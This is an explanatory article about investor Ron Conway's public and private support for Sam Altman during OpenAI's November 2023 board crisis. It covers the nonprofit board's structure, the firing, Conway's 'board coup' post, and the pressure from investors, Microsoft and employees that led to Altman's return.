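# Ron Conway's support for Sam Altman in the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

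## OpenAI's nonprofit board and Conway's ties to Altman before the firing

Ron Conway is an American investor who founded SV Angel. He is a long-standing friend of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. When OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, Conway publicly called the firing a "Board coup" and worked to bring him back. Altman returned within five days. He later wrote that he was "reasonably confident OpenAI would have fallen apart" without Conway and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI*).

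### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In late 2024 Altman talked about its origins on The Social Radars, a podcast whose two hosts have long worked at the start-up programme Y Combinator. He recalled that the founders expected to write papers, and that a nonprofit seemed to suit their worries about the technology's safety. They knew the work would be expensive but underestimated the cost by a factor of about a hundred, and donations could not cover the difference. In 2019 OpenAI began taking investors' money through a capped-profit subsidiary, which limited how much they could earn.

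By November 2023, the charity OpenAI, Inc. owned and controlled a for-profit company, which in turn controlled the capped-profit company OpenAI Global, LLC. Employees and most investors held their interests through a separate holding company, which owned the larger part of OpenAI Global. Microsoft owned a minority stake. Most of the organisation's money had come in at the bottom of this structure. The charity reported gross receipts of about $5.4 million on its 2023 tax return, at a time when the business it controlled was valued at about $80 billion.

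The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owed their duty to its mission, which required them to put the safety of humanity ahead of the company's success and even its survival. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out if they dislike a decision. OpenAI's investors had no such vote and no right to a board seat. The for-profit subsidiary had no separate board on which they could have sat, and Altman told The Social Radars that the nonprofit board "was and is our only board".

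Investors could see OpenAI's unusual governance before they invested. Vinod Khosla's firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019 as its first venture-capital investor. Khosla later said the governance had made the company "almost impossible to diligence", meaning to check as investors normally do. Fortune (2023) reported that his initial investment was still twice as large as any other he had made in forty years.

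The directors also had a quick way to act. Under bylaws that dated from January 2016, a majority of them could remove any director by written consent, without warning and without a formal meeting. In November 2023 there were six:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
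- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner acted against Altman. They held four of the board's six votes, which was enough to act without Altman or Brockman present.

Three directors had recently left the board. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in OpenAI, left over a conflict of interest. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president. Shivon Zilis left because Elon Musk, with whom she has children, was starting a competitor. Altman believes he would not have been fired if even one of the three had stayed. But with a seventh director, four votes would still have been a majority, so that person could have stopped the decision only by changing a colleague's mind. With two more directors, the four who fired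 him would have needed a fifth vote.

### Why the board fired Altman

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. It gave no examples. Staff soon learned from an internal memo that the cause was not "malfeasance", which ruled out the most obvious explanations without providing another. Conway and others who took sides that weekend therefore had very little information from the board.

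It later emerged that in the autumn of 2023 Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents, with commentary, and sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages. He alleged in these memos that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and had deceived them about internal safety protocols. In one, he listed "Lying" as the first item in a pattern of behaviour. In a May 2024 podcast interview, which Hetzner (2024) covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She said he had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate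 information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Altman disputes much of this. He spoke to The Social Radars of "personal power issues" and some legitimate safety questions on which he disagreed with the board, and said he was very proud of OpenAI's safety record. He conceded that he had tried to get one director off the board and had handled it badly. Lawyers from the firm WilmerHale, who investigated after his return, concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether the directors were right to distrust him.

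### Conway's career and his habit of stepping in

Conway worked at the chip maker National Semiconductor in the 1970s, then helped build Altos Computer, where he ran marketing and eventually became chief executive. In interviews with The Social Radars, he says he made his first angel investment in about 1984, during a break from Altos. He put his own money into Natural Language Incorporated, a very young company in Berkeley that was trying to make computers understand ordinary language. The technology was decades early and the money was running out, so Conway went to Microsoft to sell the company. After they agreed on terms, he told Bill Gates he would not leave without a signature. Microsoft's new general counsel came down, and a few hours later Conway had a one-page letter of intent.

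After Altos was sold to the Taiwanese manufacturer Acer, Conway turned to angel investing full time. He learned the trade by sitting in on board meetings with Don Valentine, the founder of the venture-capital firm Sequoia. He and Ben Rosen, a former Morgan Stanley analyst, decided to look only at internet software. According to SV Angel's *Our Founder's Story*, Conway later helped arrange Google's Series A, its first large round of venture funding. SV Angel says it has also worked with Twitter, Meta, Airbnb, Coinbase, Stripe and Pinterest. Fortune (2024) described Conway as a major Democratic donor and recalled his old nickname, the "Godfather of Silicon Valley".

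Founders often wanted Conway's help because of his contacts. *Ron Conway Explained*, an article on the website of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives an example. The narrator's company was about to lose its largest prospective customer, an American telecommunications firm that planned to sign with a competitor later that week. The company had already appealed to the president of the customer's division and tried its venture-capital contacts. Only the chief executive or the chairman was left to approach, and a colleague suggested Conway, who had invested in the company but whom the narrator did not yet know. The episode fits Conway's claim that he can immediately connect a young founder with executives from earlier generations of the industry.

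Conway also describes enjoying confrontation. He told The Social Radars about an early conference at which the journalist Kara Swisher interviewed Mark Zuckerberg on stage while Zuckerberg sweated heavily in a thick coat. Conway thought she was browbeating a founder. He went backstage, cornered them both and told Swisher so, and he recalls a heated exchange full of four-letter words. She did not apologise. He said of people who have mistreated a founder, "I'm going to be right in their face", and he looks forward to it more when they have higher standing. He includes investors and "other people who are being unfair to founders", a description broad enough to cover a nonprofit board and one that leaves little room for the possibility that the board has a good reason.

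### How Conway and Altman knew each other

Public sources do not clearly show when the friendship began. Altman entered Y Combinator's first group of start-ups in 2005 with Loopt, an app that shared the location of people's phones. Sequoia invested in the company, which Altman sold in 2012. Conway has said that SV Angel was in its early days "very tied at the hip with Sequoia", so the two men may well have met in those years. But Altman did not mention Conway when he discussed Loopt at some length on The Social Radars, and the Sequoia connection is only weak evidence that Conway invested in Loopt.

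The link through Y Combinator is firmer. The programme funds start-ups in groups, trains them for three months and introduces them to investors. Altman became a part-time partner there in 2011 and was its president from 2014 to 2019. SV Angel invested in so many of its companies that, at an alumni retreat with a couple of hundred founders, Conway counted more than half as good friends. He spoke at Y Combinator's Startup School in 2012 and again in 2014, the year Altman took over. In Y Combinator's recording, *Ron Conway at Startup School SV 2014*, the interviewer introduces him by saying "Ron Conway is the man". Summify's *Ron Conway*, an index of his video appearances, also lists a discussion of start-up fundraising with Altman but gives no date.

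Altman and Conway both fought with start-ups' investors on the founders' behalf. Altman remembers spending a "shocking amount" of his time as president on these fights and found them the most draining part of the work, while Conway apparently enjoyed them.

Conway and Altman also backed some of the same people. Altman put $15,000 into the payments company Stripe around 2010 for a two per cent stake, and SV Angel lists Stripe among its companies. Conway was an angel investor in Airbnb, whose co-founder Chesky met Altman at Y Combinator in 2009 and received his advice there, Rogelberg writes. As ChatGPT took off, Chesky advised Altman in turn, sometimes for three hours every other week.

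The clearest case of the two working together dates from March 2023, eight months before the firing. Silicon Valley Bank, which held the deposits of many start-ups, collapsed, and founders risked losing the money they used to pay their staff. Conway led the technology industry's response. Altman spoke to people in government who, he felt, did not grasp how serious the situation was. He told The Social Radars that Conway had been the "real MVP" and that his own part had been small, since he had simply carried out a few requests from Conway without question. When the board fired Altman in November, he in turn needed Conway's contacts.

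### Did Conway have a stake in OpenAI?

It is unclear whether Conway was defending an investment of his own in November 2023. Press coverage has grouped him with OpenAI's business partners, and Rogelberg describes him as an investor in Airbnb and a power broker between Altman and OpenAI, but neither identifies a stake in OpenAI.

The best evidence that SV Angel held a stake in OpenAI at some point is F4 Fund's investor database, which lists OpenAI in SV Angel's portfolio, along with its competitors Anthropic and Mistral. The entry gives no purchase date. SV Angel's own history doesn't name OpenAI, but its list of companies ends with "and more", so the omission proves little.

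The date SV Angel invested in OpenAI matters more than the listing. Before 2019 OpenAI was a charity with no shares to sell, and Khosla describes his firm as its first venture investor. SV Angel could have bought a stake at any time after that, including in the years since Altman's return, when OpenAI has raised far larger sums. SV Angel mostly backs very young companies, but OpenAI's size does not rule out an early purchase. According to the encyclopedia entry *SV Angel*, the firm used to make later-stage investments through special-purpose vehicles, separate companies set up to hold a single investment. Such a holding would be easy for outsiders to miss.

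If SV Angel owned part of OpenAI in November 2023, Conway stood to lose money from Altman's dismissal, as Khosla did, and was protesting at least partly as an investor. If it bought in later, he spoke as Altman's friend, with no direct claim on the company. He would still have had a professional reason to speak up. SV Angel promises to "assist founders when things get tough", and founders choosing between investors would have noticed if Conway had stayed quiet while a board dismissed one of the best-known founders he knew.

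## Conway's "board coup" post and his part in Altman's return, 17–22 November 2023

### What Conway wrote

Late on Friday 17 November, within hours of Altman's firing, Conway wrote on X that it was "a Board coup that we have not seen the likes of since 1985", the year Apple's board pushed out Steve Jobs. He called the decision "shocking" and "irresponsible" and said it did not do right by "Sam & Greg or all the builders in OpenAI". The directors had also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he had then resigned as president. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) quotes the whole post. It also reports that Silicon Valley's investors were rallying to Altman and that some expected him to start a new company within days.

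Other well-known people in technology also posted that Friday. Fortune (2023) quoted Chesky, who called Altman "one of the best founders of his generation", and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who called him "a hero of mine". Unlike Conway, neither man criticized the directors in the lines Fortune quoted.

Conway can't have known much about the board's reasons. The board had given no examples of Altman's lack of candour. Altman told Chesky that day that he was as uncertain as everyone else, according to a New York Times reconstruction of 9 December 2023, which drew on interviews with more than 25 people and also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. So when Conway called the firing irresponsible, he was relying on how the board had acted and his own opinion of Altman, because he had no way to judge the case against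 Altman.

This seems to have been Conway's only public post on the crisis. Press coverage of the following days, including Altman's return, quotes no other.

Conway wrote about what the board owed Altman, Brockman and the staff, but did not mention the charity's mission, which the directors had a duty to serve. OpenAI's executives had argued with the board about that duty on Friday afternoon, when about fifteen of them joined a call with the directors from a conference room in San Francisco. The directors said that Altman had lied to them but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

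Altman later showed some respect for that answer, calling it "what courage of convictions actually looks like" in a January 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek interview (quoted in *OpenAI #10* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz), though he disagreed with everything the board had concluded and done. Nothing in Conway's post suggests he had considered that a director might honestly think this way.

### Was it a coup?

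Others besides Conway also used the word "coup". An employee shouted "This is a coup" during the executives' call with the board. Gruber (2023) quotes the journalist Kara Swisher as reporting that one person on Altman's side called it a coup, while another source thought it was the right move. At a staff meeting the same day, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". "You can call it this way," he said, according to a transcript. He said he understood why they had chosen the word but disagreed with it, because he thought the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

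Sutskever was right about the board's authority. A coup is a seizure of power by people who have no right to it, and four of the six directors had the right to dismiss the chief executive. They also didn't take his job themselves, but appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. By the weekend they were willing to take Altman back and give up their own seats if their successors could exercise meaningful oversight of him, an anonymous person familiar with the board told the Washington Post, whose article also ran in Gulf News as *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*. Someone on the board's side had an obvious interest in saying so, but three of the four did leave the board under the final deal, which suggests they were not trying to seize power.

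The way the directors acted is much harder to defend. On the afternoon of 16 November, the four of them held a video call of about fifteen minutes and voted one by one to remove Altman. He was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race. When he joined a scheduled call with Sutskever at noon the next day, he found the three independent directors there as well. They had left out Brockman, the board's chairman. Brockman posted that night that he had learned of his removal from Sutskever on a separate call shortly after Altman's (Fortune, 2023). Gruber, who understood that Brockman had heard five minutes before Altman did, wrote that he had never heard of a board firing a chief executive behind the chairman's back. Swisher had reported that the directors found Altman manipulative and headstrong. She thought that sounded like a typical Silicon Valley chief executive, though she allowed that OpenAI might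 not be a typical company. She wrote that the directors had "a lot of explaining to do".

According to the Times, the directors kept their plan secret because they feared that Altman would marshal his network against them if he found out. Conway was a good example of that network, and his post that night suggests that they were right. But secrecy helped only until the announcement, after which they had to persuade staff, partners and investors who had heard nothing in advance. On the advice of OpenAI's outside lawyer, they limited what they said in public, so Altman's friends faced almost no competing account of what had happened.

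"Coup" therefore fairly describes the surprise and the lack of a hearing. But Conway's readers probably took it to mean that the directors had no right to remove Altman, and he offered no argument for that.

### The comparison with Apple in 1985

Conway was in the computer industry when Jobs left Apple. Others also compared Altman's firing to Jobs's departure. Ashlee Vance, a writer at Bloomberg, posted that it was like Apple firing Jobs, but after the iPhone had become the best-selling computer in history.

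*Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) is the best account from that weekend of the parallel with Steve Jobs's departure from Apple. Jobs had founded Apple with Steve Wozniak in 1976. By 1985 he was thirty and was sharing power with John Sculley, whom he had recruited from Pepsi. Apple's Lisa and Macintosh computers sold worse than expected. Jobs and Sculley fell out and took their differences to the board, which sided with Sculley. Jobs left, and people still disagree about whether he resigned or Apple fired him. He started another computer company, Next. Apple bought it in 1997, and Jobs returned twelve years after he had left.

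The two cases are similar in that a board parted with a co-founder who had become the public face of a new technology but did not own enough of the company to prevent it. Altman had no equity in OpenAI, which Lichtenberg and Ivanova contrast with Mark Zuckerberg's control of his company.

Some of the differences even support Conway's argument. Jobs knew he was in a fight and could put his side to Apple's directors, while Altman learned of the decision after the vote. Apple's board was also responding to disappointing sales, whereas OpenAI had the most talked-about product in the industry. Anyone who judges a board by how the business is doing would find the 2023 decision much stranger than the 1985 one.

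Apple's directors answered to shareholders and had to choose between two executives with rival ideas about how to run the company, whereas OpenAI's had to decide whether they could trust the chief executive of an organisation whose purpose was to create "safe AGI" for the benefit of humanity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Good sales could not show whether Altman deserved that trust. On the Saturday, when the reasons for the firing were still mostly guesswork, Lichtenberg and Ivanova wrote that if idealistic nonprofit directors had removed him for straying from the mission, the story would turn out far stranger than Apple's.

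By making the comparison, Conway also invited readers to assume that OpenAI's directors were making the same mistake as Apple's board in 1985. People remember Apple's decision as a blunder mainly because of what Jobs did after 1997, which nobody on the board could have foreseen. Conway made the comparison on the day OpenAI's directors made their decision, before anyone could know how it would turn out.

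His claim that nothing like it had happened since 1985 is also doubtful. Twitter, which SV Angel has worked with, removed its co-founder Jack Dorsey as chief executive in 2008, and investors forced Travis Kalanick out as Uber's chief executive in 2017. Altman's removal was more sudden than either, and he returned within five days, far sooner than Jobs returned to Apple.

### How Conway and Chesky changed Altman's plans

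The Times reported that Altman asked the directors "How can I help?" on the noon call. They urged him to support an interim chief executive, and he assured them that he would, but he changed his mind within hours.

In those hours, Brockman resigned, and OpenAI's executives told the directors that they would all leave unless the directors stepped down that night. Altman began to think about founding a new company, but Chesky and Conway pressed him to reconsider. Chesky said Altman should be ready to "fight back at least a little more". The Times did not quote any advice from Conway, so his part in this conversation is known only in outline.

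Altman confirmed some of this in January 2025, when he told Bloomberg Businessweek that his first reaction had been to start another AI company and that he had planned to pitch ideas to investors with Brockman. Rogelberg, who summarised the interview, wrote that Conway and Chesky helped talk Altman out of starting a company. She then quoted Chesky's line from the Times, so her article may not be independent evidence for the friends' advice, and the Times remains the main source for it.

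Its report is believable, partly because Altman's allies would have had little reason to invent an unflattering story in which he gave the board an assurance and then dropped it. It is less clear whether he broke his word. He had agreed to support an interim chief executive, and Murati, who held that post, was at his house the next day with more than two dozen of his supporters. She told the board that she could no longer do the job. Altman could argue that he never turned against her, though lobbying to get his position back was plainly not what the directors had asked of him.

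It is also unclear when Altman decided to return. According to the Times, he decided to take back what he felt was his after Chesky and Conway had spoken to him, and before D'Angelo and McCauley phoned him shortly before eight on Saturday morning. But Altman said in January 2024 that he had not thought of returning until directors called the morning after he was fired (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'*). A year later he told Businessweek that two directors wanted to discuss his return, and that he was "supermad" and refused, then agreed on condition that the whole board resign. The Times says they asked him to help stabilise the company, which could mean much the same as discussing his return.

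Conway had more influence in the first version, in which he and Chesky persuaded Altman to fight for his job. In the second, they only kept him from committing to a new company overnight, and the directors themselves raised the possibility of his return. Stopping him may still have mattered a great deal, because Altman would have had much less reason to take the directors' call if he had spent Friday night signing up investors and colleagues for a rival.

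Rogelberg writes that Chesky helped broker conversations between Emmett Shear, Altman and OpenAI later that weekend. Chesky was a friend of Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, whom the board named interim chief executive on Sunday night. Rogelberg calls Conway a power broker too but gives no comparable example of what he did.

### The "rogue board" remark and a text in December

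In his other public statement that week, Conway told the Washington Post that "ninety plus percent" of OpenAI's employees were prepared to leave for Microsoft because they felt "a rogue board of directors" had mistreated Altman. He said he had never seen such loyalty anywhere.

The article appeared on Wednesday 22 November, after Altman and the board had reached their deal, but Conway spoke as if employees were still threatening to leave. He probably made the remark on Monday or Tuesday, after most of the staff had signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft. His figure was about right, since more than 700 of about 770 employees signed.

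Conway used the phrase "rogue board" to describe how the staff felt about the directors, although his post on X leaves little doubt that he agreed. The letter did not prove that every signatory shared his view, since employees had money at stake in OpenAI's survival as well as loyalty to Altman.

The rest of the Post's article was much less friendly to Altman. A person familiar with the board's proceedings said the directors had acted because he was trying to avoid any check on his power and would not consider a board not heavily skewed in his favour. If they believed this, removing him was close to a board's central duty, and "rogue" is the wrong word. The article also quoted Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher who had gone to Google DeepMind. Irving had posted on the Monday that Altman was always nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions and had treated others worse.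 Irving was also one of OpenAI's "builders", to use Conway's word, as was Sutskever, its chief scientist, who took part in the firing but changed sides on the Monday and said he regretted his role.

The Post also reported that Paul Graham, Altman's mentor and the founder of Y Combinator, had flown from Britain to San Francisco four years earlier to remove Altman as Y Combinator's president because he was concerned that Altman was putting his own interests first. Graham has since denied firing him. According to the article, Conway and Altman became friends shortly after Altman founded Loopt in 2005, so they had known each other for most of two decades when OpenAI's board fired Altman.

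Conway continued to support Altman after his return. In early December he texted Altman to ask whether he had a "plan B to stop the postulation" about the firing, adding, "its not healthy and its not true!!!" Altman replied that he was working with the board: "They really want silence but i think important to address soon." The new directors had promised an independent investigation, but Conway had judged the claims untrue before it reported in March 2024.

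The Times published this exchange within days. Only the two men and anyone they had shown it to could have supplied it, so one of them may well have wanted people to know that Altman was eager to clear his name. If so, Conway's private message was also partly a public statement.

### Altman's thanks in "Reflections"

Altman (2025) gave his fullest account of Conway's help in a long footnote to *Reflections*, an essay published in January 2025. He wrote that many people had done enormous amounts of work for him and for OpenAI, but that Conway and Chesky "stood out from all others". He said they worked around the clock for days, stayed calm, gave good strategic advice and used their "vast networks for everything needed". He added that they "stopped me from making several mistakes and made none themselves", and that he was sure they had done a lot he did not know about.

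Altman's essay is first-hand evidence that both men put in a great deal of time and that he relied on them, but it comes from the person who gained most from their work. Altman does not list the mistakes or describe any of Conway's calls. When the essay came out, Fast Company Middle East noted that nobody had thoroughly reported what went on behind the scenes.

The new company was presumably one of the mistakes. The praise fits less well with Altman's demand that the whole board resign. In the Businessweek interview, published the same day as the praise, he said of the demand, "I wish I had taken a different tack than that". He made it on the Saturday morning, after Conway and Chesky had begun advising him. They may have argued against it, had no chance to comment, or agreed with it, which would have been a mistake by Altman's own account.

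Altman believes that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without Conway and Chesky. He was in a good position to see how close the staff came to leaving, but could not know what would have happened if his friends had stayed out of it. The directors might have settled with him anyway, since they were discussing his return by Saturday. Or Altman might have started his company on the Friday and taken much of the staff with him, in which case Conway and Chesky helped OpenAI considerably.

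Mowshowitz argues that much of the threat to OpenAI came from Altman's own side, because Altman and his allies set the board one public deadline after another and made it clear that the company would not survive if the directors refused. The record partly supports him. According to the Times, Altman and his allies told the directors on Sunday 19 November to resign by ten in the morning or everyone would leave. The directors had also contributed to the danger by firing a popular chief executive without an explanation his staff could accept. Altman credits Conway with saving OpenAI, but Conway was helping the side that had set the deadline, and part of the danger was a walkout that Altman's camp was threatening.

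## How investors, Microsoft and employees made the board reverse the firing

The directors had the legal right to keep Altman out throughout the crisis. Even after Sutskever changed sides on Monday 20 November, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held three of the four remaining board seats. But by then nearly all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and an investor had suspended a deal to buy their shares.

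### The five days

- Thursday 16 November: The four directors sign the document dismissing Altman and tell Murati that she will be interim chief executive.
- Friday 17 November: The board fires Altman at noon. Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resign by the evening.
- Saturday 18 November: Altman and the directors begin to discuss his return. Microsoft's lawyers set up a new subsidiary in case he needs it.
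- Sunday 19 November: The talks fail. The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, and Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and his colleagues.
- Monday 20 November: Hundreds of employees sign a letter telling the board to resign. Sutskever signs too.
- Tuesday 21 November: The two sides settle, and OpenAI announces Altman's return late that night.

Much of the detail became public through *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. They suggest that the talks failed partly over who would sit on the next board. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get his colleagues to agree on a list, but that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's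 chief executive, had told D'Angelo it didn't work.

Fortune (2023) reported that Murati was trying to rehire Altman and Brockman that day. She seems to have already rehired Altman, because when he asked her by text whether D'Angelo knew she had done so, she said yes. The directors appointed another chief executive anyway. Murati told Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". If she described their view accurately, the threat of a walkout had not yet changed their minds on Sunday night.

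### Thrive's share purchase and the other investors

The firing interrupted a tender offer in which investors led by the venture-capital firm Thrive Capital were going to buy shares from OpenAI's employees. The offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, nearly three times the $29 billion valuation that Fortune was still using that weekend. According to Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI “boardroom coup” that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023), the offer was due to end at the beginning of December, so employees were about two weeks away from being paid for their shares.

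Within hours of the firing, Thrive put the purchase on hold and suggested that it would go through only if Altman returned. Employees could soon read about the risk to the sale in press reports, including Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). Thrive had an ordinary commercial reason to wait, because it had agreed the price when Altman was running the company. But Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, had known Altman for years and evidently saw himself as taking a side, since he later said, "We just immediately went to war."

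Other investors could offer to fund a rival. Vinod Khosla posted that his firm wanted Altman back at OpenAI but would "back him in whatever he does next" (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023, *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*). The investment firms Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global also reportedly worked for Altman's return. Several investors considered writing their OpenAI stakes down to zero, and some considered suing.

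### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no board seat. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that examined more than 200 of the court documents, found that Microsoft's 2019 agreement gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure. GeekWire's examples do not include choosing the chief executive, and the board did not consult Microsoft. Murati called Nadella only ten to fifteen minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired.

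By Saturday evening Microsoft had the papers ready for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., which it could register when the state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk". Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, almost twice what it had invested in OpenAI.

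Nadella said in a deposition that this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but he was more afraid that the staff would go to Microsoft's competitors. In public, he and Shear both insisted that the partnership with OpenAI remained solid (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft was meanwhile preparing to hire most of the people who made the partnership valuable.

The offer also made it harder for the directors to defend their position by appealing to OpenAI's mission. On Friday, Toner had told the executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That was easier to argue if destroying the company would stop or slow its work. But researchers who moved to Microsoft would presumably continue much the same work under an ordinary company, with no charity above it that could dismiss the person in charge.

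### What an employee stood to gain by signing

About 745 of roughly 770 employees signed the letter. Suppose, for example, that one of them had $2 million of shares to sell to Thrive, a plausible figure for someone who had been there for a few years. Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. If the staff sold all of that $1 billion, it would average about $1.3 million per employee.

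| Outcome | The $2 million of shares | Job and future pay |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | The employee sells them to Thrive | Continue at OpenAI |
| Altman stays out and most staff leave | No sale, and the company is nearly empty | Continue at Microsoft, if it keeps its promise |
| Altman stays out and most staff remain | No sale for now, but the company still works | Continue at OpenAI under Shear |

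One signature hardly affects the outcome. If it raises the chance of Altman's return by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $2,000 to this employee. But if all the signatures together raise that chance from 20 to 80 per cent, they are worth $1.2 million, so the employee has good reason to want colleagues to sign too.

Employees took little risk by signing, because they wrote only that they might leave and could join Microsoft if they did. The main risk in refusing was that the letter would fail, which would probably have ended the share sale to Thrive. Someone who refused while almost everyone else signed would still have got the $2 million if Altman returned, but would then have had to work for him as one of the few people who had not supported him.

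Microsoft's terms would not have made up for the lost sale. GeekWire describes the $25 billion as enough to match employees' compensation and unvested equity (shares promised but not yet earned), but the $2 million in the example is stock the employee already owns and can sell. Microsoft's public promise to match pay also seems to have come after the letter began to circulate, which would mean many people signed with little more than the assurance of a job. An employee who cared only about money would have wanted to threaten to join Microsoft without actually having to do it.

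### Loyalty, anger and the board's silence

Many of the signatories had other motives. Employees posted hearts in support of Altman, along with the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Colleagues called and messaged those who hesitated, imploring them to sign. In the letter, the staff complained that the directors' conduct had put all their work at risk and that Murati had been replaced after two days. Altman knew about the letter before the directors received it, and texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it.

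De Vynck and colleagues reported that some employees thought Altman's focus on consumer products and revenue was at odds with the mission. These employees might have supported the board, but they heard nothing they could use to defend the firing. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff on Saturday that the firing had nothing to do with OpenAI's safety practices or its finances, and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Shear then posted that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

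On Sunday the directors said in a statement that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on it. Toner complained in her testimony that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and had not realised "that she was the wind". Murati could have told her colleagues much more than the statement did, since Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo about Altman had come from her.

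Murati, by contrast, testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. The directors seem to have been counting on her to make the decision legitimate while she was waiting for reasons from them that she could repeat.

The directors were also unprepared for the reaction. Sutskever said in his October 2025 deposition that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

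### What changed the directors' minds

Sutskever is the clearest case, because he changed his position in public. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) covered his statement of regret and his threat to quit unless the board resigned. In the deposition, he said he had come to believe OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman did not return. He gave the same reason at the trial in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

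Sutskever also had a large financial interest. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* valued his stake at about $7 billion by the time of the trial, though it was worth far less in 2023. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend. Colleagues and friends also appealed to him, including Brockman's wife, Anna, whose wedding he had officiated. She told him he was a good person and could fix this. His own explanation is believable, but he had several reasons to want the same result.

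Sutskever's signature mattered even though the other directors still had a majority without him. Early on Monday, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" She answered that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed.

Toner said the board had two options left. One was "Control Z", the keyboard shortcut for undoing a mistake, and the other was that "the company falls apart". The directors had already looked for alternatives. According to Sutskever, they discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic, a competing AI company, would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. The technology executives Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang reportedly turned down the job of chief executive. Shear accepted it, but he could not run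 OpenAI for long without its staff.

Murati also testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". In a June 2026 interview she said that it would have "imploded" without her involvement, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. A Chinese account of the same interview, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), opens with the claim that OpenAI would probably have broken up if Altman had not returned. But in the remarks it quotes, Murati is talking about what would have happened if she had not acted quickly.

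Altman has said much the same about Conway and Chesky. He and Murati could both be right if OpenAI needed all three, but each is guessing what would have happened otherwise. Both describe the same danger, that the staff would leave. Thrive's condition and Microsoft's offer probably mattered mostly because they made leaving attractive to employees and the threat of it believable to the directors.

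### How much could Conway's support have added?

Conway's "Board coup" post and his calls with Altman's team, which sometimes lasted hours a day, were part of a wider campaign. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist, urged Altman to be aggressive on social media, and Conway texted Lehane and Chesky to demand a public-relations offensive. According to someone with knowledge of their conversation, Altman told Murati that his allies were "finding bad things" to damage her reputation and those of others who had moved against him. Altman does not recall saying this.

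Public support from a well-known investor could have reassured employees that Altman would have money and friends if he started again. It also let people hear from Altman's supporters while the board said little. Both effects were probably small, because the staff knew Altman far better than they knew Conway, and Khosla had made a more concrete promise of money. Many employees also went straight to Altman and Brockman. GeekWire quotes an email from that weekend in which Scott described a "whole horde" of them who had expressed their loyalty and said they would resign.

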